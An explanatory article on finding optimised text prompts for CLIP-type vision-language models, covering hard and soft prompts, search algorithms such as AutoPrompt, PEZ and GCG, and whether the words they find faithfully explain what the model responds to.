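# Explaining vision-language models with optimised text prompts

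## What is an optimised prompt, and how could it explain a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is an AI model that processes both images and text. Some score how well a picture and a sentence match; others take a picture and a question and reply in words. People usually steer such a model with a prompt, which is text they write themselves. An optimised prompt is text that an algorithm finds instead. The algorithm tries words from the list the model accepts and keeps those that raise a score, such as how well the text matches a particular photograph.

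Engineers wanted optimised prompts because a small change of wording can alter a model's accuracy considerably. These prompts might also help explain a model. A model's internals are numbers, but an optimised prompt consists of words, which a person can read for clues to what the model picks out in an image. Most work on this idea has used CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator that processes its prompts with a CLIP-type text component.

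### How CLIP scores a sentence against a picture

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image, such as a photograph of a brown dog lying on a lawn, into a long list of numbers, a vector called an embedding. The text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes how OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million images with accompanying text. Training adjusted both networks so that each image's embedding was similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other images' captions.

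The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For an image embedding f and a text embedding w it is

cos(f, w) = (f · w) / (‖f‖ ‖w‖),

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. This number is the CLIP similarity, and most of the searches for optimised prompts try to push it up.

*Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP's text encoder turns a sentence like "a photo of a dog" into an embedding. CLIP first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols that the model treats as single units. Each token has a numeric ID in a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries. CLIP adds a start marker and an end marker, and caps the whole sequence at 77 tokens. It then uses each ID to look up a vector of 512 numbers, the token's embedding. These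 vectors enter a Transformer, a type of network that combines information across the tokens. A final linear step turns the Transformer's output at the end marker into a single embedding for the whole text. A prompt search changes the Transformer's input and tracks the resulting similarity score.

CLIP can sort pictures into classes without any training for that job, a use that researchers call zero-shot classification. A person writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a car", and CLIP gives the picture the class whose sentence scores highest. To turn the scores into probabilities, CLIP computes

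p(dog) = exp(cos(f, w_dog)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(f, w_j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the classes and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the model favours the leader. Suppose the dog on the lawn has a similarity of 0.27 with the dog sentence, 0.23 with the cat sentence and 0.18 with the car sentence (invented figures). With τ at 0.01, the probabilities come to about 98%, 2% and 0.01%. A gap of 0.04 in cosine is enough to settle the answer, which is partly why wording matters so much. On one set of everyday object photographs, Zhou and colleagues found that putting "a" in front of the class name raised accuracy by more than 5%.

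### Hard and soft prompts

An algorithm can improve on the prompt "a photo of a dog" in two ways. It can search for better tokens, which produces a hard prompt, made up entirely of vocabulary entries. Or it can adjust the model's input vectors directly, which produces a soft prompt. For example, it can replace the four token embeddings for "a photo of a" with four vectors of 512 numbers each, then gradually change all 2,048 numbers until the model makes fewer mistakes. The resulting vectors need not match the embedding of any token.

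Soft prompts usually fit a task better, partly because every hard prompt is also a possible soft prompt. Its token embeddings are particular settings of those 2,048 numbers. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore cannot score below the best hard prompt on the images used in the search. It is also easier to find, because an algorithm can adjust the numbers gradually in the direction that helps. A hard prompt can only change by swapping whole tokens, and even eight tokens allow more than 10^37 combinations to search.

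With 16 labelled images per class, CoOp, the soft-prompt method of Zhou and colleagues, beat hand-written prompts by about 15 percentage points on average and by over 45 points on satellite photographs. Jin, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models*, compared soft and hard prompts on the same 11 image collections. With 16 images per class, CoOp's soft prompts reached 73.0% accuracy, and hard prompts from a token-by-token search reached 61.1%. Their own method, which assembles large sets of ordinary English descriptions, reached 70.3%, and the plain template reached 56.0%. With one image per class, the English descriptions did better than the soft prompts, at 63.8% against 59.3%. The advantage of soft prompts therefore depends on having enough examples to fit all their numbers.

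A person cannot read a soft prompt. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives the example of a familiar prompt whose embedding might begin (0.30, 0.20, …) and move to (0.29, 0.21, …) during training. A reader can't tell from these numbers which concept has changed, and the new vector need not correspond to any sentence. An algorithm can swap each learned vector for the nearest token in the vocabulary, but the resulting words often perform far worse than the vectors did.

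Hard prompts give up some accuracy, but people can read them, edit them and use them with other models. Editing works when the prompt contains the relevant word. In *Visually Guided Decoding*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) recovered a fluent prompt from a picture, changed "winter" to "spring", and got an image generator to produce the same scene in the new season. Hard prompts transfer between models because every model can split text into its own tokens. A soft prompt doesn't transfer this way because its vectors belong to one model's embedding space, and another model may not even use vectors of the same length.

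A hard prompt found on one model may not work well on another. Jin and colleagues took hard prompts that a token search had found on a small CLIP model and tried them on a larger one. Accuracy was 53.02%, compared with 71.07% for the plain template. Their example for the dog breed "pug" begins "hey darby pls violets kissestc", and they compare such strings to codes that work for only one model.

### What an optimised prompt can describe

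An algorithm that optimises a prompt needs a score to maximise, and that score determines what the resulting words are about. Nearly all work in this area uses one of three scores.

| Target | What stays fixed | What the algorithm varies | Question that the words bear on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One image | the image and both encoders | the whole prompt | Which words does the model place closest to this picture? |
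| A class or set of images | a collection of images and both encoders | one prompt for the whole collection | Which words come closest, on average, to all these pictures? |
| A task | labelled images, the class names and the model | the words around each class name, or a description of each class | Which wording makes the model do this job best? |

Work on single images is called prompt inversion. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) searched for the tokens that minimise 1 − cos(f, w) for a given image, which maximises the CLIP similarity. For a night scene, the resulting prompt mixed non-words with "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main things in the picture. For the dog on the lawn, the same search might return "dog", "lawn", a breed name and some meaningless tokens.

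Wen and colleagues then tested their prompts by giving them to Stable Diffusion, a check that many later experiments also use. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings that guide every step. The second version of Stable Diffusion shares its text encoder with a public CLIP model, so Wen and colleagues could search for a prompt using CLIP alone, then give it to the generator and see whether the new picture resembled the original. On one collection of web images, prompts of eight tokens produced pictures with an average similarity of 0.697 to the originals, as measured by a separate, larger CLIP model. Soft prompts of the same length, also fitted with CLIP, averaged only 0.408, so a high score during the search did not guarantee a similar picture, even though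 the generator used the same text encoder.

The match between generator and text encoder matters for hard prompts too. Kim and colleagues got worse results when they searched with a CLIP model other than the one aligned with Stable Diffusion. Many newer generators have moved away from CLIP, so findings from Stable Diffusion may not apply to them. *i1* (2026), a paper on an openly released generator, traces the shift from CLIP-style text encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to language models such as T5, and its own generator uses a descendant of T5.

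Given a set of images, the algorithm averages the score over all of them. Details found in only one image, such as a dog's collar, then have little effect, and words for what the images share score higher. *POET* (2025), a tool for varying the output of image generators, ran this kind of search on groups of related pictures. From one group it recovered "experienced apostle with beard" and "writing manuscript", along with a few gibberish words. *If CLIP Could Talk* (Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach, 2024) applied the averaged score to whole classes, such as a species of flower or a breed of dog. It trained a language model to write descriptions instead of searching token by token. The reward was the average similarity between a description and the images of the class, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model's original way of writing.

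A prompt used to tell classes apart must match the right class more closely than the wrong ones, so the best wording for a task can differ from the best description of any one class. "Furry pet on a lawn" may lie close to every dog photograph and still be useless for telling dogs from cats, because it lies just as close to the cats. Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, searched for the wording that made four detection models, which draw boxes around whatever a prompt names, best at finding cowpea flowers in pictures of crops. Starting from "a flower", they varied the plant name, colour, size, growth stage and other features. For one model, OWLv2, "a closed bud" raised the detection score on computer-generated field images from 0.002 to 0.471, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For another, Grounding DINO, no wording they tried scored higher than the single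 word "flower".

### From the best-scoring words to an explanation

Treating any of these prompts as an explanation means inferring from the highest-scoring words that the model responds to the concepts they name. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues explain the reasoning. Training has moved matching texts and images closer together, so by the model's measure a description is accurate when it is close to the images. A search that rewards closeness will therefore favour descriptions that mention the features the model relies on. Features that recur across many of these descriptions should be the ones the model uses to represent the class.

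The first half of this argument is sound, because the score does come from the model. The second half doesn't follow, because the score is for the whole string of tokens, and a human reader decides which concepts get the credit. Some of the high-scoring descriptions in the study had the form "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the class name, which mentions no feature of a flower or a dog. Lundqvist and colleagues suspect that OWLv2 responded to the winning words about closed buds because of size rather than stage of growth. Buds usually look small in photographs, and so do cowpea flowers in a field.

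In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation of a language-processing system plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

An optimised prompt can be plausible without being faithful to the model. Suppose nearly all of a CLIP-type model's training photographs of dogs had grass in them, and its image encoder learned to respond to the grass and hardly at all to the dog. Those photographs had captions containing the word "puppy", so the text encoder places "puppy" close to pictures of grass. A search over a hundred dog photographs then returns "loyal brown puppy". Any reader would accept that as an account of what the model responds to, but it is unfaithful because the model would give the prompt a high score for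 an empty lawn and a low one for a dog on a kitchen floor. Had the search returned "mown turf, summer", the same reader would probably have dismissed it, though it would have been more faithful. *SAGE* (2025), a paper on bias in CLIP, describes a similar mechanism, in which the model can come to rely on land backgrounds when it matches pictures to "a photo of a landbird", a caption that mentions no background.

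A high similarity score does not distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the text and the image are close together in the embedding space. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar point about text-only language models. It discusses a method in which one network describes another model's internal state in English and a second network tries to rebuild the state from the description. If the second network succeeds, the description contained enough information to identify the state, but it may still be wrong about what the state does. Similarly, an optimised prompt can identify the right region of the embedding space with words that misdescribe why the image is there.

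Readers also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it is more useful to establish how faithful it is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

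## How does an algorithm search for the best real words?

An optimised prompt contains the highest-scoring words that one particular search found. A search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the words it returns depend on how it moves through the vocabulary and where it gets stuck. The model may score other words higher, which matters to anyone reading the prompt as an explanation.

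### The problem and its size

Let V be the vocabulary and M the number of tokens in the prompt, which the researcher chooses in advance. Given an image with embedding f, the algorithm looks for tokens t₁, …, t_M from V that minimise

L(t₁, …, t_M) = 1 − cos(f, w(t₁, …, t_M)),

where w(t₁, …, t_M) is the text embedding of the whole sequence. Researchers call L the loss. The target f doesn't have to come from an image. Wen and colleagues also used the text embedding of a long prompt as the target, and the search then returned a much shorter one. With only three or four tokens, Stable Diffusion still produced pictures with similar content.

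CLIP's 49,152 tokens allow 49,152^M different prompts. The last column of the table assumes a computer that can score a million prompts a second.

| Tokens (M) | Possible prompts | Time to score them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49,152 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 | 2.4 billion | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 3.8 years |
| 8 | 3.4 × 10^37 | about 10^24 years |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10^75 | about 4 × 10^61 years |

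The search is hard because the text encoder combines the tokens, so "hot" has a different effect before "dog" than before "stove". If each token added a fixed amount to the score, an algorithm could pick the best token for each position separately, and an eight-token prompt would need only 8 × 49,152 = 393,216 evaluations.

Finding the best hard prompt is also difficult in a formal sense. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process only text. They considered the problem of deciding whether any prompt within a length limit can reach a target loss, given a transformer and a set of questions with required answers. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a large family of equally hard problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Finding the prompt with the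 lowest loss is at least as hard, so it is NP-hard.

Their proof starts from a standard member of that family, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the letters meets all of them. Yu and colleagues show how to convert any such puzzle into a small transformer whose vocabulary has one token for each letter and one for each condition. The transformer measures how often each letter's token occurs in the prompt, with a frequent token standing for "true" and an absent one for "false". It gives the required answer a high enough probability only if the assignment in the prompt meets every condition. A fast method that always found such a prompt when one existed would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The proof needs only one question-answer pair, so the problem is hard even with a single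 target.

The theorem covers worst cases, and Yu and colleagues constructed their transformers for the proof. They also say that it applies only to finding the very best prompt. Most practical searches stop at a prompt that is good compared with its neighbours, and the theorem does not rule out finding one quickly. The theorem also allows the prompt to grow with the task, but CLIP caps prompts at 77 tokens, so for CLIP the numbers in the table are the more direct obstacle. Either way, researchers have no guarantee that a search has found the best prompt.

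Choosing the prompt length M also involves a trade-off. When Wen and colleagues allowed longer prompts, the loss kept falling, but the images Stable Diffusion generated from them resembled the originals most at about 16 tokens. They concluded that long prompts overfit because the extra tokens match quirks of the target or the encoder that don't carry over to the generator. Yu and colleagues derived a related limit for text-only transformers, showing that a prompt's performance on some examples reliably carries over to new ones only if the number of examples is at least roughly proportional to the prompt's length. Prompt inversion usually has only one image to work from, so a similar limit would favour short prompts.

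### Swapping one token at a time

One way to search is to change one token, keep the change if the score improves, and repeat. An eight-token prompt has 8 × 49,151 = 393,208 possible single swaps, and scoring each one takes a separate run of the text encoder. The gradient can be used to estimate these scores with less computation. For each number in the input, it gives the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates.

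Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, worked out how to apply this to text, where nothing can change "slightly". They represented each symbol as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet. Swapping symbol a for symbol b moves the 1 from one place to another, so the estimated change in loss is the gradient's entry at b minus its entry at a. Written with token embeddings, this becomes

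change in L ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g,

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. A single forward pass and a single backward pass therefore give an estimate for every possible swap at every position.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the method to find small edits that made a network misclassify news stories, which it processed letter by letter and sorted by topic. In a story about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's answer from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. They found that a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts and continues editing each one, worked better than always taking the edit that looked best.

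Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, turned the idea into a search for prompts. Their models processed only text and filled in a missing word. To test whether such a model could judge film reviews, they put a few adjustable tokens between the review and the gap. They then looked at which words the model expected there. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the adjustable positions and compute the gradient there.
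2. Use the estimate above to rank every token in the vocabulary, and keep the top k (10 or 100 in the film-review runs).
3. Put each of these k tokens into the prompt and compute its actual score on a fresh batch of examples.
4. Keep the best one, then check the new prompt against examples that the search has not used.

At the end, the algorithm returns the best prompt from the whole run, which may not be the last one it tried. For the film reviews, it found "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With those tokens, the language model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a sensible hand-written prompt.

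A toy example shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, each with an embedding of two numbers: dog is (1, 0), wolf is (0.8, 0.6) and snow is (0, 1). The prompt is one word long, and the text encoder passes its embedding through unchanged. The target image has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). All these vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the dot product: 0.60 for dog, 0.96 for wolf and 0.80 for snow. Wolf is the best word, and the search starts at dog.

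For vectors of length 1, the gradient of the similarity is f − cos(f, w)w. At dog this is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). The loss is 1 minus the similarity, so its gradient is the same vector with the sign reversed. The estimated gain in similarity from swapping dog for another word is the difference between the two words, multiplied by (0, 0.8):

| Swap | Estimated gain | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
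| dog → wolf | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| dog → snow | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The estimate wrongly ranks snow first because it assumes that the similarity keeps rising at the rate it has at dog. The curve bends, and snow is far enough from dog for this to change the ranking. With a shortlist of two, AutoPrompt computes the actual scores and picks wolf. With a shortlist of one, the search moves to snow. The gradient there is (0.6, 0), which gives an estimated gain of 0.60 for going back to dog and 0.48 for wolf. So the search returns to dog and alternates between dog and snow forever, although wolf is better than both.

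The exact scores are slow to compute because each swap takes k extra runs of the model. Shin and colleagues spent two days on eight graphics cards trying out settings for the film-review task. Wen and colleagues considered the one-candidate version as a baseline that needs less computation, but on the same kind of text-only task it did worse than a method that moves the embeddings gradually.

### Why projecting after every step stalls

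Instead of jumping from token to token, an algorithm can treat the prompt as M vectors and move them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The vectors then leave the vocabulary, and the algorithm has to bring them back by projection, which replaces each one with the nearest token embedding. Waiting until the end of the search to do this would amount to rounding off a soft prompt, with the usual loss of performance. The alternative is to project after every step:

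P ← Proj(P − γg),

where P holds the M vectors, Proj is the projection and γ is the step size.

In the toy example with a step size of 0.25, this method never leaves dog. The first step moves the vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2). That point is 0.2 away from dog and about 0.45 away from wolf, so the projection sends it back to (1, 0). The second step starts from the same point and computes the same gradient, so the projection undoes it too, even though both steps move in the right direction.

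A larger step would help. Any step size between about 0.42 and 1.79 moves the vector from dog to wolf in one update and keeps it there. Above 2.5, it jumps past wolf and lands on snow. In a real model, the distances between tokens vary and nobody knows the right range beforehand. Wen and colleagues identified this as the main weakness of methods that project at every step. The embeddings stagnate if the nearest tokens are far away and the step size is badly tuned, and the step sizes that work depend heavily on the model. In their text-only experiments, they ran these methods with step sizes of 1, 3 and 10, and their own method with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. FluentPrompt, one of the older methods, also adds random noise to each update, which can push a vector far enough to reach a new token.

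### PEZ, line by line

Wen and colleagues' own algorithm, PEZ, keeps the partial progress in a hidden copy of the prompt. They took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Early training methods for these networks rounded the weights after each update, and researchers got better results by storing unrounded weights and rounding only when they ran the network. PEZ does the same with words:

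1. Start with a hidden copy P of M vectors, drawn at random from the real token embeddings.
2. Project each vector in P to the nearest token embedding, and call the result P′. This is a hard prompt.
3. Run P′ through the text encoder, compute the loss, and take the gradient g at P′.
4. Update the hidden copy: P ← P − γg.
5. Go back to step 2. After the last round, project P once more and return its tokens.

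In step 3, the algorithm measures the gradient at real tokens, so the search responds to how the model treats actual words rather than points between them. In step 4, it applies that gradient to P, whose vectors usually lie elsewhere. The method is a heuristic because a good direction at P′ is not guaranteed to be a good direction at P. But small updates in the same direction now add up until the nearest token changes.

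In the toy example, two updates are enough to reach wolf:

| Update | Gradient taken at | Hidden copy afterwards | Nearest word | Its similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | dog | (1, 0.2) | dog | 0.60 |
| 2 | dog | (1, 0.4) | wolf | 0.96 |
| 3 | wolf | (0.958, 0.456) | wolf | 0.96 |
| 13 | wolf | (0.538, 1.016) | wolf | 0.96 |
| 14 | wolf | (0.496, 1.072) | snow | 0.80 |
| 15 | snow | (0.646, 1.072) | wolf | 0.96 |

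Wolf is the best available word, but it doesn't match the image perfectly, so the gradient at wolf is not zero. Each round therefore adds the same small step, (−0.042, 0.056), to the hidden copy. After twelve steps the copy is closer to snow than to wolf, so the prompt changes to snow and gets worse. The gradient at snow then moves the copy back, and the search keeps switching between the two words.

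If the search stopped after update 14 and returned its current word, it would return snow. The published version of PEZ returns its final projection, but later users have tended to record the score at every round and keep the best prompt. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes this practice in a search for tokens that make an image generator favour one attribute, such as a particular gender. That search uses the same loop with a different loss. It inserts a few adjustable tokens near the end of an existing prompt, runs a single denoising step of Stable Diffusion, and uses a classifier to estimate the attribute from the generator's internal activations. The search in *POET* also uses this loop.

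With CLIP, Wen and colleagues ran PEZ for 3,000 updates with a step size of 0.1. They used the AdamW optimiser, which smooths and rescales the gradients, so real runs are less regular than the toy example. PEZ's advantage over projecting at every step was modest. In regenerating web images, the older method averaged 0.689 and PEZ 0.697. In text-only tests, the two were almost level at judging sentiment, while PEZ scored about 77% at sorting news stories by topic, against 74% for the older method. The stall in the toy example can happen in practice, but careful tuning mostly avoids it.

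The hidden copy has also drawn criticism. In *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) object that methods like PEZ optimise continuous vectors that often lie in regions with no valid token. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) describe a later method, PH2P, as delaying the projection and taking into account which denoising step the prompt is meant to influence.

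The projection step also lets a researcher control which words can appear. When Wen and colleagues restricted it to a bank of artist names and stock phrases, the average similarity on AI-generated art rose from 0.711 to 0.740. When they banned the word "Afghan", the search found other tokens that led the image generator Midjourney to reproduce the famous photograph of an Afghan girl. So a word's absence from an optimised prompt is only weak evidence that the model doesn't connect it with the image, because the search may have found other tokens with a similar effect.

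### Coordinate-gradient search and random search

Unlike PEZ, which follows the gradient directly, *Greedy Coordinate Gradient* (GCG) goes back to swapping tokens and uses the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. At each step it estimates the effect of every possible swap, as HotFlip does, and shortlists the most promising ones. It then computes the exact loss for a random batch from the shortlist and keeps the best candidate. AutoPrompt tests replacements for one position at a time, whereas a GCG batch can contain swaps at any position.

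Random search does not use the gradient. It changes one token at random in each of many copies of the prompt, scores all the copies and keeps the best. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, explain why it picks new tokens from the vocabulary instead of making random moves in the embedding space. Moving a token's vector a short random distance would almost always leave it closest to the same token, so the prompt would rarely change. Projecting at every step fails for the same reason.

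Williams and colleagues compared these methods with PEZ on recovering a prompt from an image. They took 100 human-written Stable Diffusion prompts, generated ten images from each, and ran every method on every image. GCG, random search and PEZ each had 3,000 steps to maximise CLIP similarity. GCG and random search scored 512 candidates at each step, or about 1.5 million prompts per image. PEZ needed only one forward and one backward pass per step, so it ran much faster. Scoring candidates with the image generator itself was infeasible because it would have required generating at least 512 images at every step.

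To see how quickly the methods converged, the researchers also checked a subset of the prompts at 75 points during the run. GCG and random search came close to their best results within about 25 steps, less than 1% of the run, and then barely improved. PEZ improved more slowly but for longer, and its prompts eventually produced pictures closer to the originals than those of GCG or random search. On a measure of similarity to the wording of the original prompt, PEZ overtook both within about 100 steps.

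All the methods were maximising CLIP similarity, and PEZ came a close third, behind GCG and a method that adds one token at a time with help from a language model. However, PEZ's prompts reproduced the picture best. This is a reason to prefer GCG's prompts for explaining CLIP itself and PEZ's for studying the image generator.

PEZ's path also resembled the toy example. Most prompts along the way scored much lower than the other methods' prompts, but occasional sharp peaks matched them. Williams and colleagues suggest that PEZ explores the space of prompts more widely, while GCG is better at refining a prompt it has found. They also see PEZ's dependence on stopping at the right moment as a possible weakness.

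They were most puzzled by how little the gradient helped GCG. GCG uses it to estimate the value of every swap, yet performed about as well as random search, which has no such estimate. PEZ's results had suggested that the gradient was informative, so they expected that combining it with exact scoring would work better than random search. They left the result unexplained.

Part of the answer may be that most of the improvement comes from scoring candidates exactly. For an eight-token prompt, the best of 512 random swaps will rank, on average, about 770th among the 393,208 possible ones, in the top 0.2%. Early in a search, when many swaps would improve the prompt, a swap of that rank is good enough. The gradient also ranks swaps unreliably over the distances between tokens, and in the toy example it put snow ahead of wolf. A shortlist chosen by gradient may therefore improve little on a large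 random batch.

Both methods also change only one token at a time, which would explain why they stop improving so early. Suppose the picture shows an ice cream and the current prompt is "hot dog". Getting to "ice cream" takes two changes, and if "ice dog" and "hot cream" both score worse than "hot dog", a search that takes only improving swaps can't get there by that route. A prompt that no single swap can improve is a local optimum, and knowing the exact value of every swap would not help the search leave it. PEZ updates the vectors at all positions at once, so several tokens can change together, and it continues even when the new prompt is worse. Williams and colleagues suggest that PEZ may also succeed because its optimiser shrinks the hidden vectors slightly at each step, which could make it less likely to settle on the first good prompt it finds.

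None of the three methods improved significantly when given more than eight adjustable tokens. The researchers caution that small changes to a method's settings could alter their results, and that a few models dominate the field. All the pictures came from one version of Stable Diffusion.

The choice of search method also affects which words are found. For the same picture of a goblin, PEZ's prompt included "smiling", "creepy" and "orc", random search's included "oaks" and "grassy", and GCG's included "criticalrole", the name of a Dungeons & Dragons web series. Each prompt alone would give a reader a different idea of what CLIP associates with the picture. Running several searches and looking for words that recur is an easy way to guard against this.

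### Searching with probabilities

Many recent methods have a language model write and refine the candidate prompts, as Jin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe. Other methods still search for individual tokens but replace the single current prompt with a set of probabilities.

Diao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models*, developed an early version for text-only models that companies offer as an online service. Users of such a service can see the model's outputs but can't compute gradients through it. The method gives every candidate word a probability at each position in the prompt. It draws I prompts at random according to these probabilities, computes the loss of each, and updates the probabilities p_i at position i by subtracting a small multiple of

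(1/(I − 1)) Σ_k (L(T_k) − L̄) ∇ log P(t_i^(k)),

where T_k is the k-th prompt, t_i^(k) is its word at position i, and L̄ is the average loss of all I prompts. If the prompts with "wolf" in third place do better than average, wolf becomes more likely in third place, and if they do worse, it becomes less likely. Subtracting the average matters because the updates were too erratic without it.

The method couldn't handle a full vocabulary because long candidate lists made its updates unstable and sometimes made them diverge. Diao and colleagues therefore limited the list to between 50 and 200 words and phrases from the task's training texts. This is a serious restriction for explanation, because the prompt can only mention concepts that are already on the list.

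The method also treats the probabilities at different positions as independent. It can learn that "ice" is good in first place and "cream" in second, but it can't record that they are good only together. *STEPS* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates probabilities for whole combinations of tokens. A full table of these would need one entry for every possible prompt, so STEPS assumes that the table has a simple underlying structure, known as low rank, which lets far fewer numbers approximate it. It fills in the approximation step by step from the prompts it samples, and narrows the set of tokens under consideration to limit memory use. It is designed to avoid both of the older problems, the errors that come from rounding continuous vectors to tokens and the local optima that trap one-token swaps.

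They report that STEPS beat earlier methods on several tasks. Buchnick and colleagues later compared it with PEZ by measuring how similar the regenerated pictures were to the originals. STEPS scored 0.76 against PEZ's 0.73 on everyday photographs from MS COCO, and 0.65 against 0.64 on celebrity portraits. Both scored 0.75 on AI-generated art. STEPS appears to be better, but by a margin similar to PEZ's lead over its own predecessors.

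Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, go further and treat the whole search as a sampling problem, again for text-only models. They assign each prompt a probability in proportion to

P(examples | prompt) × P(prompt).

The first factor is high when the prompt makes the model produce the right answers, and the second is high when the prompt is fluent according to a language model. The algorithm then samples prompts using Markov chain Monte Carlo. It uses the gradient to propose changes to the tokens and accepts or rejects each change at random, with the odds set so that, over a long run, it visits prompts in proportion to their probability. Because it sometimes accepts a worse prompt, it can escape local optima. It also runs several copies of the search in parallel, some of which accept worse prompts more readily, and swaps prompts between them.

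If the chain runs for long enough, it produces a sample of good prompts with their relative weights. This is more useful for explanation than a single best prompt, because a word that appears in nearly every sampled prompt probably matters to the score, while a word that appears in only one may be there by accident. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a CLIP-sized vocabulary with an image as the target.

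## What have the recovered words shown about images, classes and biases?

The experiments on images use simpler searches than BayesPO. Wen and colleagues ran one of the earliest in 2023, a test of PEZ that later work still uses for comparison.

### Single images

Wen and colleagues took 100 random images from each of four collections: web pictures from LAION, everyday photographs from MS COCO, celebrity portraits from Celeb-A and AI-generated paintings from Lexica.art. For each image, PEZ searched for eight tokens, Stable Diffusion 2 generated new images from them, and a separate CLIP model compared these with the original. The researchers averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

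PEZ was compared with CLIP Interrogator, a tool that turns pictures into prompts. CLIP Interrogator starts with a caption from BLIP, a captioning model, and adds the stock phrases that CLIP scores closest to the image until the prompt reaches the 77-token limit. The phrases come from a bank of 5,265 artist names and 100,970 expressions collected from prompt writing.

| Method | Tokens | Web pictures | Everyday photographs | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art |
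| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator, shortened | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

CLIP Interrogator's lead is small except on AI-generated art, where it has an advantage because its bank contains most of the phrases people typed to make those paintings. It loses on portraits, where the bank has few words for real faces. At eight tokens it falls far behind, and on web pictures it needs 32 tokens to reach 0.694. So eight recovered tokens, many of them gibberish, give the generator about as much information as a full-length prompt made of a caption and stock phrases.

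That result is for the whole prompt. In the prompt for the night scene, "milkyway" and "campfire" probably contributed most, but the table doesn't score them separately from the non-words around them. Another prompt contained an emoji, which Wen and colleagues thought stood for the trees at the sides of the picture and for its colour scheme. They suggest that the search picks emoji because one symbol can carry a lot of information. This may be right, but they based it on comparing the emoji with the picture by eye.

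They also joined the prompts for two unrelated images, one of painted horses on a beach and one of a realistic forest sunset, and Stable Diffusion drew a scene that combined them. This suggests that recovered tokens keep some of their effect in a different prompt, but the evidence is a handful of examples without scores.

### Why more words can describe an image less well

Eight tokens leave little room for detail, but PEZ's prompts overfit beyond about 16 tokens. Their CLIP similarity to the image rose, but the images generated from them resembled the original less. This is probably made worse by a mismatch in how the text is used. The search uses only the embedding that the text encoder produces at the end marker, while Stable Diffusion uses the encoder's output at every token. For example, adding "harbour" to the prompt for the dog on the lawn might raise the CLIP similarity from 0.410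 to 0.412 (invented figures). The end-marker embedding has hardly moved, but the generator now has a token for "harbour" and may well draw boats. The same mismatch could explain why soft prompts score so badly in the table, because their vectors can fit the end-marker embedding without making sense at the other tokens.

A word that appears only when the search fills 32 tokens deserves less trust than one that appears when it fills eight.

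### What several images have in common

PEZ can also fit one prompt to several images. Wen and colleagues gave it a few pictures in the same artistic style and put the recovered tokens into templates such as "a tiger in the style of" and "the streets of Paris in the style of". Stable Diffusion then generated tigers and streets in a similar style.

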